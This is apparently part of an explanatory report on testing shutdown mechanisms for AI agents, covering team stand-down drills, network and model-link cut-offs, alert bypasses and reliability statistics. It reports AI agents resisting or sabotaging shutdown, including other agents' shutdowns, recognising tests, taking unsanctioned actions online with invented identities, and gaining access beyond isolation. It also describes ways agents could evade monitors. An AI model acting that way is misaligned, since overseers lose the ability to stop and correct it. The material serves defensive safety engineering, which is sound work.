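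Confirmation should come from outside the system that carries out the stop. Tsipursky does not accept a green indicator on a dashboard as proof and suggests that an outside evaluator verify that access has ended. The best evidence is in the systems that would receive the agent's actions, such as the vendor's inbox, the account database and the firewall's records. An operator can also test the checker by starting one harmless copy of the agent that is missing from the usual list and seeing whether the checker finds it. OpenAI reported a complete stop in July but had missed a checkpoint, which is a good reason to include this step.

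Finally, people have to be able to manage without the agent and restart it safely. A Eurasia Review article says defence programmes should show that operators can continue essential functions without the AI. According to Gulf News, staff may need to correct records and check for unfinished transactions and active scheduled work before a restart. The checker should watch again afterwards, because a job that seemed to have gone may return when the service that runs it restarts.

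### Stopping a team of agents

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* described a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The organisation has to run the drill while agents are working as a team. The article recommends giving agents no system access until they have shown that they will stop.

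The argument for testing agents in teams comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown what they could do together.

Size alone makes a team of agents harder to stop. Suppose a team has 1,200 agents, a stop order reaches each with a probability of 0.999, and failures are independent. A test on one agent would almost certainly pass, but the chance of stopping all 1,200 would be 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.30, and on average 1.2 agents would keep running. Even one agent left running is too many if it can start new agents or hand out tasks.

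A team drill could begin with three test agents that share a task. The operator stops one of them and checks whether the others finish its work or use its credentials. If they do, stopping a single agent does little to contain the group, and the operator needs a way to stop all of them. The operator then stops all three at once and looks for messages or files that would let a new agent resume the task.

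The drill should also test the technical cut-off separately from the agent's obedience to a stop instruction. An agent connects to files, accounts and tools through software called a harness. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a convincing instruction to stop does little good if the agent can keep using its tools. But if the agent obeys the instruction at once, the drill doesn't show whether the cut-off works. The reactor at Salem had the same problem when a working trip device hid the failure of another. The operator can avoid this by replacing the agent with an ordinary script that ignores every message and keeps trying to use the tools. Unlike a capable model, the script won't invent a way round the controls.

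### Cutting the network and the link to the model

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. The agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the model.

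An operator with all three controls should test them one at a time, because each leaves something different running.

| Control | What it should stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | The harness and its use of tools | Scripts and agents that it started elsewhere |
| Restrict network access | Traffic from the machines behind the restriction | Local work, and jobs already on outside systems |
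| Cut the link to the model | New decisions by every agent that uses that link | Scripts that need no model, and agents that switch to another one |

If the operator used all three shutdown methods together, the drill would pass even if two had failed. Testing each alone shows whether the operator has any backup. A final run with all three should then check that they don't interfere with one another. For example, cutting the network first might cut off the staff who need to revoke credentials or cancel outside jobs. Those staff need a separate way to connect that the agents can't use.

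The NCSC's advice on records also helps with the test. According to Turner, the agency recommends collecting the agents' transcripts along with access logs, proxy activity and network traffic, and preventing changes to the logs where possible. An agent that can edit its own log could erase the evidence that it continued after the stop.

### Four tests and what they cover

The plan needs several tests because no single one checks the whole halt mechanism without unacceptable disruption. The least disruptive is an alert drill that nobody on duty expects. The organisers run a harmless script that imitates suspicious behaviour, and the responders have to notice the alert, verify it and find someone with authority to order a stop. Tsipursky suggests a useful scenario, in which an agent has to summarise a document containing an instruction to forward records to an unfamiliar address. The script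 can imitate an agent that has followed the instruction.

The organisers should end the drill just before the stop takes effect, once the duty manager has logged in to the stop tool and reached the last confirmation screen. Otherwise the alert drill and the halt tests can both pass even though the duty manager's account has no permission to stop anything. The NRC found the same kind of gap between overlapping reactor tests. The organisers also have to watch for real alerts and call off the drill if one arrives.

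The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. A drill on a weekday morning doesn't test that. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Drills could follow the same order, as long as a night drill succeeds before the agents run unattended at night.

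An alert drill is more demanding than a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation of an attack involving an AI system, held in June 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts to practise sharing information and working together. Such an exercise can expose confusion about who does what, but it can't show that a pager fails to ring or that a stop command does nothing.

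A partial halt stops one live agent, customer or cluster. The operator checks that the target stops and that everything else continues, because an overbroad stop is also a failure. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down everything to stop one agent can do more damage than the incident. It recommends having a way to revoke one agent's credentials and access without affecting the rest of the business. This requires each agent to have its own identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises businesses to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity. If two agents share a password, a partial halt will reveal the problem, because revoking the password stops both.

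To test a full halt, the operator builds an isolated replica of the service, with its own login system, monitoring and simulated customers, then switches it all off. The replica allows tests that would be reckless on the live system, such as stopping everything while test agents try to carry on. The operator needs to check the isolation first. TechRadar describes evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Scripts are safer than capable agents for most of these runs, so the operator can save the agents for questions that tests with scripts can't answer.

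Finally, the operator can halt the live service in a planned window, with fallback services ready. For the broadband provider, the fallback might be staff who handle outages by hand. In the first such test, the operator should move customers to the fallback and confirm that it works before halting anything, so that a weak fallback delays the test rather than causing an outage. Later tests can switch customers automatically. The checker should also check that the fallback does not continue the stopped agents' tasks with another model.

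The next table shows which faults each test should reveal. The entries are judgments about which parts of the mechanism each test exercises, so they are less certain than measured coverage.

| Fault | Unannounced alert drill | Partial halt | Full halt of a replica | Full halt in a planned window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misses dangerous behaviour | Only for the behaviour staged | No | For any behaviour staged | No |
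| Nobody answers, or nobody on duty can order a stop | Yes | No | No | No, because staff expect it |
| Stop command or revocation fails | No | For the chosen target | Yes, if the replica matches | Yes |
| Queued or delegated work survives | No | For the chosen target | For the kinds of work planted | Yes, if the watch is long enough |
| A running copy is missing from the list | No | Rarely | No | Yes, with independent evidence |
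| Stop or recovery tools depend on what the halt switches off | No | Rarely | Yes, if the replica includes them | Yes |
| Fallback or restart fails under full load | No | No | Only with realistic load | Yes |
| **Disruption** | An hour or so of responders' time | One customer, agent or cluster | None for customers, but it needs spare hardware | Every customer |

The planned full halt covers the most faults, but it misses the human faults in the first two rows because everyone knows what will happen and when. The alert drill covers those faults and requires almost no resources. An operator who could run only two kinds of test might combine frequent alert drills with frequent partial halts, but a missing copy or a circular dependency could then go unnoticed for years.

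The operator should halt the live service only after the replica has passed its test, because a failed restart does much less harm on a replica. Nobody should prepare the live service in ways that make the halt more likely to succeed, such as deleting old credentials or updating the list of running copies the week before.

Replacing credentials should have its own test. SANS also asks how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so for real rather than on paper. A test of a full halt can pass without testing this, because stopped agents don't use their passwords, though an attacker or a surviving script might.

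### Muted alerts and disabled automatic stops

A test can fill the on-call team's screens with false alarms, and an automatic stop can end a run that researchers want to observe. Staff therefore bypass these safeguards by muting alerts or disabling stops. The rules that plants use for bypassing a transmitter under test also apply here, with a few changes.

One named owner requests the bypass and remains responsible until it ends. According to Turner, the NCSC recommends naming the people or groups responsible for each agent's activity. The agent's own credentials must not allow it to mute an alert or disable a stop. The operator can test this by trying each with those credentials and confirming that both attempts fail.

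The mute should end automatically at a set time, even if the test runs late. Muting an automatic stop needs more care, because if the stop comes back on while the test agent is still misbehaving, it will end the run, just as a transmitter put back in service with test pressure still on it would trip the plant. This is acceptable for a test run that costs little. Where an abrupt stop could cause harm, an alarm should warn staff before the mute expires, and they should end the staged behaviour before it does.

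While an alert is muted for a test, someone with the authority to stop the agents has to watch them. A person can't follow an agent that takes several actions a second, so the operator should also slow the agents down or remove their permission to change anything outside the test until the alert is back on.

**The checker should test that protection is back, not just look at the setting.** They should send a harmless test event through the monitoring and see the page arrive on the responder's phone. For an automatic stop, they should let it end a dummy process.

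It's also best to mute as few alerts as possible. The operator can label test traffic and mute only the alerts with that label. A separate system has to apply the label, because an agent that could label its own traffic could switch off its monitor. Anyone who approves muting an alert for an agent whose stop is disabled should treat the combination as a complete loss of automatic protection.

An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Eurasia Review, shows why a test needs substitute monitoring when the usual safeguards are off. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect hacking, were disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer,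 whose review was not a planned safeguard, refused the code. On 28 July, AISI detected unusual data transfers through other monitoring. It terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, which is still a long time for an agent with internet access.

Frequent bypasses can also be a sign that the stop is badly set. The security company Check Point warns that users may bypass mechanisms that interrupt work too readily, as ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports. It says a stop can leave a software migration or a customer's service request unfinished, for example. Check Point has an interest in this argument because it sells an alternative that steers agents back to their task. But industrial plants have the same trouble with alarms that ring too often. The operator should count how often staff mute each alert and find out why before blaming them.

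### Testing after releases as well as on dates

Because software changes can break the stop, the number of releases since the last test may matter more than the number of months.

Suppose the stop works at first, and each release has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it. If nobody tests or repairs it, the chance that it still works after 50 releases is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61.

Now suppose the operator runs a partial test after every release, which finds 60 per cent of these defects, and repairs whatever it finds before the next release. The chance that a release leaves a hidden defect falls to 0.4 per cent, and the chance that the stop works after 50 releases rises to

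0.996⁵⁰ = 0.82.

| Releases since the last full test | No tests | Partial test after every release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Only a full test removes the remaining defects and resets the risk of failure to the first row of the table. An emergency is equally likely to come after any of the 50 releases, so the average risk matters more than the last row. On average, the stop would fail on about 22 per cent of demands without tests and about 10 per cent with partial tests, which is roughly the most that SIL 1 allows. Adding a full test after every tenth release would lower the average to about 2 per cent.

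These results depend on the assumptions that only releases can break the stop, that they do so independently of one another, and that no release accidentally repairs an earlier defect. They also depend on the full test finding every defect and each repair working without introducing a new fault. The 1 per cent rate is only illustrative. At 3 per cent, the two figures after 50 releases would be 0.22 and 0.55, and at 0.2 per cent they would be 0.90 and 0.96. An operator can replace the assumed rate with its own by counting how many releases broke the stop in past tests.

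The calculation also assumes that the partial test always misses the same kinds of defect. A test that stops one agent will never find a restart that fails at full scale, however often it runs. If the misses were random, so that each test had a 60 per cent chance of finding any defect still present, later tests would catch what earlier ones had missed. The stop would then work about 99 per cent of the time after each test. Choosing a different agent, cluster or type of queued job for each test can raise reliability partway towards that figure.

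"Release" has to include other changes besides a new model. For example, a new harness can break the stop even if the model stays the same, because the harness determines which actions an agent can take. The following table lists a suggested minimum test for each kind of change, by analogy with the tests that plants run after maintenance.

| Change | Test before agents run unattended |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Replica drill with a team of agents, including staged misbehaviour |
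| New harness, tool or permission | Partial halt with planted jobs and credentials |
| New cluster or cloud provider | Partial halt there and an independent count of running copies |
| Change to login, monitoring or stop tools | Full halt of the replica |
| New on-call rota or change in who may order a stop | Unannounced alert drill |

Some faults appear without any new release, such as when a certificate expires, an employee with the only password leaves, or an outside service changes how it cancels jobs. Each test therefore needs a deadline as well as a list of changes that trigger it, and the operator runs the test at the deadline or after the first listed change, whichever comes first.

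### What to record and when to suspend operation

The test record should let someone who was not there work out what happened. It should include the versions of the model, harness and stop tools, and the times of the staged event, the alert, the acknowledgement, the stop order, the agent's last action and the confirmation that it had stopped. It should also list every job, credential and copy that survived, which control stopped each agent, and any bypass that was already on when the testers began. If a person had to stop the agent by hand because the automatic stop did not work, the automatic stop has failed its test. Testers should keep as-found and as-left results separate, as they would in a plant.

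The operator should decide before the test which results will suspend operation, because after a failure customers will be waiting and the operator will have reasons to carry on. Tsipursky's rule is that after a failed test, the mechanism must be repaired before the agent's permissions expand. That is too weak for an agent that already has dangerous permissions, since it could keep them while the shutdown mechanism is broken.

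After the automatic stop failed on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the pause would last until the company had validated that the gap in its network controls was resolved and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose. In Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, a spokesperson said that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is looser because outsiders can check whether a gap has closed but can't check a company's confidence. Neither condition mentions a successful repeat of the automatic stop, which would be an obvious requirement.

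How much the operator suspends can depend on what failed. If an agent keeps acting after the order, or a revoked credential still works, the operator should withdraw permissions from every agent that relies on the same control until a repeat test passes. If the stop works but takes too long, the operator can remove the permissions that make a fast stop necessary. For example, the broadband agent could go back to preparing repair tickets while engineers work on the delay. If nobody answers a night-time page, the agents can continue during office hours with someone watching.

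A failed confirmation deserves the same response as a failed stop. If the checker misses the planted copy, the operator doesn't know how many real copies the last test missed and needs to review earlier passing results that relied on the same list.

When one shutdown route fails, the agents need not stop immediately if another route does the same job and has passed its own test. If the process stop is broken but the network cut-off still works, for example, the operator could set a time limit like the 48 hours that US regulators gave reactors with one faulty trip device. If the operator has only ever tested the two routes together, it has no evidence that the second works alone, and the agents should stop until that route has passed its own test.

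## What a passed test does and does not show about an AI shutdown

If an operator orders a halt in a planned drill, every agent stops on time, and an independent checker finds nothing still running, that is good evidence that the halt works for that software under that day's conditions. It takes a further inference to conclude that the halt would also work in an emergency next year. For a valve, there are formulas that support this inference, but they depend on assumptions that an AI system can violate.

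### Software does not wear out

The formula λτ/2 assumes random failures at a steady rate, but software does not wear out as a spring does. Suppose a release contains an error that makes the stop command miss any job scheduled more than a day ahead. The command would then fail whenever such a job exists, even if it had passed ten tests without one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute software failures to design faults triggered by specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than by an excess of some identifiable stress.

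Safety standards differ on whether statistics apply to software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software and recommends it most strongly at SIL 4. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, warns engineers not to treat the level of care taken in development as a failure rate. It also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods were not considered trustworthy.

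Daniels and Tudor side with the aircraft standard. Ladkin and Littlewood, whose view they dispute, accept that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. But nobody knows when that will happen, so a probability can still describe the failures. If one emergency in 50 involves a job scheduled more than a day ahead, the faulty stop command has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02, even though the error is not random.

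That reply is sound, but it makes the choice of tests much more important. Test conditions have to vary the way real emergencies would. Repeating one drill 300 times under identical conditions gives little more evidence than running it once.

### How many passes a claim needs

If the halt fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below p, the operator needs enough passes to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

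n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

| Claim | Tests needed, all passed | Time at one test a day | Time at one test a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 | 29 | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| PFD below 0.01 | 299 | 10 months | 25 years |
| PFD below 0.001 | 2,995 | 8 years | 250 years |

A single passed test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the shutdown fails less than 95 per cent of the time. Ten passes with no failures lower that limit to 26 per cent.

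Under an IEC 61508 annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, software needs about 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 3,000 for SIL 2, so it has to reach the better end of each band. By comparison, 29 passes only just put a halt mechanism in the SIL 1 band.

An operator can automatically halt a single test agent dozens of times a day, but nobody will switch off a live service 299 times. Monthly alert drills would take almost two and a half years to produce 29 results. The evidence will therefore be strong for some technical controls but weak for the people involved and for the full halt. Since every part has to work, the weak evidence limits what the operator can claim about the whole mechanism.

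When a test fails, the operator repairs the fault and has to decide whether to restart the test count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

With the simpler arithmetic used here, one failure raises the total number of tests needed for a PFD below 0.01 from 299 to 473. If the 50th test fails, an operator who counts the earlier tests needs 423 more, while one who starts over needs 299. If the failure comes after the 174th test, counting the earlier tests requires fewer additional tests than starting over. A careful operator would choose whichever option requires more.

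### What a new release does to the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini considered far more demanding targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours on an airliner. They show that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. A good development process adds less confidence than one might hope, because few processes have a long enough record of success.

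Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem either. In the test record of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the rest take increasingly long to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

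A target of 0.1 or 0.01 for an AI halt is modest by comparison, and they accept that testing can support modest targets. But by their argument, a few years of successful drills cannot show that a halt is practically certain to work.

New releases weaken even a modest claim. Daniels and Tudor say that statistical evidence applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same kind of use. Any change restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping it, partly because a repair can introduce a new fault that reduces reliability by any amount. An operator who released new software every week and restarted the count each time would need to run 43 tests a day to reach 299 before the next release.

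The record of past releases helps a little. If all n attempts so far have succeeded and there is no other evidence, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini use this formula for development methods, but an operator could also apply it to releases. If the last ten releases all left the stop working, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of breaking it. It would take 98 such releases in a row to support the 1 per cent chance of breakage per release assumed in the earlier calculation.

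A better solution is to change the shutdown system less often than the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems because these are easier to evaluate. For example, a small program that revokes credentials and cuts network connections could stay the same while the models change. Its test results could then accumulate across model releases, as long as its success does not depend on what the model does. A new model that schedules work somewhere earlier models did not could still defeat it.

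### Calm drills and real emergencies

A shutdown test on a quiet morning, with the staff warned, leaves out much of the difficulty of a real emergency, just as a valve test below full pipe pressure leaves out much of the load. Few jobs are waiting, the senior manager is available, and nobody is arguing about whether the alert is real.

Valve engineers can partly compensate by choosing an actuator with more force than full pressure requires. Software usually has no comparable scale of stress on which engineers could add a margin. A stop command that works on 1,000 agents may fail on 1,025 because its list has room for only 1,024. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault, then fail on 29 February 2020.

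A change of task can have a similar effect on a model's response to a stop request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and gave the recordings to seven models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9 per cent of about 3,000 requests on one set of tasks and 11.7 per cent on another. Testing it only on the first set would have underestimated its failure rate on the second by a factor of 13. The wording of the request also mattered. In recorded sessions with real developers, the same model failed to comply with 6.1 per cent of requests overall, but 18.2 per cent of plain instructions to stop.

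For an assumption that may not hold, Littlewood and Strigini describe a conservative approach, which is to count every case that violates it as a failure. Suppose 299 passes show that the PFD is below 0.01 on quiet days, but the operator thinks that one emergency in five would be unlike any of the tests. The upper limit on the PFD becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208,

which is too high for SIL 1. To claim a PFD below 0.1, the operator would need tests that resemble at least 91 per cent of emergencies. This is probably too pessimistic, since the halt would work in some unfamiliar cases. Even so, a few drills at the busiest hour, or with a key manager absent, would teach the operator more than hundreds of extra tests on quiet mornings.

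The operator should also state the test conditions with the result. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. "We have a working kill switch" is too vague to check, so the operator should instead report something like "We have stopped up to 2,000 agents within five minutes during office hours."

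### When the halt and its confirmation fail together

Suppose the halt misses something on 1 per cent of demands, and the checker fails to detect 1 per cent of those failures. If the two fail independently, one demand in 10,000 ends in an unnoticed failure. Now suppose that a tenth of the halt's failures have a cause that also stops the checker from detecting them, such as a running copy missing from a list that both use. Unnoticed failures then occur on about 11 demands in 10,000.

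More tests can't expose this kind of fault, because each one counts as a pass. After 299 passes, the operator would claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.01 for a halt that might have missed the same copy every time. OpenAI's mistaken report of a complete stop in July 2026 would have counted as a pass in a drill.

A lost connection can also look like a successful shutdown. If the halt cuts the network that carries the checker's readings, the screen shows no activity whether or not any agents are still running. The checker therefore needs a regular signal from equipment that the halt should leave running, and if that signal disappears, the result is unknown.

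Even if separate teams build the halt and the checker as a precaution, they can make related mistakes. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs were individually very reliable but failed together substantially more often than expected. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the next. For example, a copy of the AI that someone started by hand, outside the usual system, would be hard for any tool to find.

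Diversity still has value. In a 1997 analysis of the same experiment, Hatton estimated that three programs voting by majority would be 5 to 9 times as reliable as one, though the gain would be much larger if the programs failed independently.

An operator can probably learn more by measuring something different than by writing a second version of the same check. Network traffic and a cloud provider's usage records can reveal a copy that is missing from the operator's own list. The operator can then estimate the checker's reliability by planting test copies in the sorts of places where real copies might be. If the checker finds 29 out of 29, the operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten such copies.

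### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike a valve, an AI model processes text about its situation, and it may respond differently if that text suggests the shutdown is a test. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models in controlled experiments interfered with a shutdown mechanism even after an explicit instruction not to.

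If a model can recognise tests, each pass would be weaker evidence that it will stop in a real emergency. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always stops in those, but otherwise ignores one stop order in ten. Its failure rate would be 0.01 across all tests but 0.1 in real emergencies. The operator would need 299 passes, instead of the usual 29, to show with 95% confidence that the emergency failure rate is below 0.1. If the model recognised every test, no number of passes would provide evidence about its behaviour in an emergency.

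The real share is unknown. Biyani and colleagues had external judges assess their tests. The judges found tests built from real developers' conversations significantly harder to recognise as evaluations than tests built from benchmarks, which suggests using recordings of real work in drills. But the tested model may be affected by different cues from those a judge notices.

Across the three sets of tasks in that study, the seven models together failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. In most of the non-compliant responses on the benchmark tasks, the model issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a drill that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

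Groups of agents may behave differently from single ones. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, 23 September 2026) covers 17 models. Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. It notes that the runs took place in controlled environments and do not show that current systems would resist a real shutdown or defeat a properly designed shutdown mechanism.

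The German trade site etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account of the study, reports that agents interfered considerably less often when the environment presented shutdown as routine. That is encouraging for operators who halt agents often, but it also means a calm, familiar drill could understate how often agents would interfere in an emergency.

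### Stopping a model without its cooperation

Whether the model recognises a test matters much less if the stop does not need its cooperation. Cutting a server's power or network connection has the same effect either way. The operator can test such a stop using ordinary scripts in place of agents, and count the passes as a plant would when testing a circuit breaker.

An external stop also avoids relying on a model to obey genuine stop requests and ignore fake ones. Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in data that the models read during their tasks, and the models had no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually complied with genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored all 32 but also ignored many genuine requests. In plant terms, stopping for a fake request is a spurious trip, and ignoring a genuine one is a dangerous failure. A network switch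 that acts only on an authenticated command from the operator does not depend on how a model interprets text.

This is the best available answer to test recognition, but it covers only the last part of the halt mechanism. Someone still has to notice the problem and have the authority to act. According to Financial Express, *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in about 80 per cent of them. Perez judged that the missing element in four out of five of those cases was legal, not technical, so testing the switch more often would not have helped.

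The answer also holds only if no AI agent operates the stop. If an operator delegates monitoring or shutdown to other agents, the shutdown depends on how those agents behave, and the results on interference between agents apply directly. The control must also reach every running copy and every job, which the operator can't guarantee for stolen weights or work on outside systems.

Most importantly, the shutdown control has to be outside the model's reach. Operators can't assume it is, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a server that was supposed to help isolate them.

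Scripts can test whether the switch works, but they can't show whether a capable agent could find a way to disable it. To test that, the operator needs to instruct a capable agent in a well-isolated replica to look for a way to reach the switch. If the agent finds none, the result applies only to that model, its tools and the time it had, so the operator should repeat the test before giving a more capable model access to the live system.
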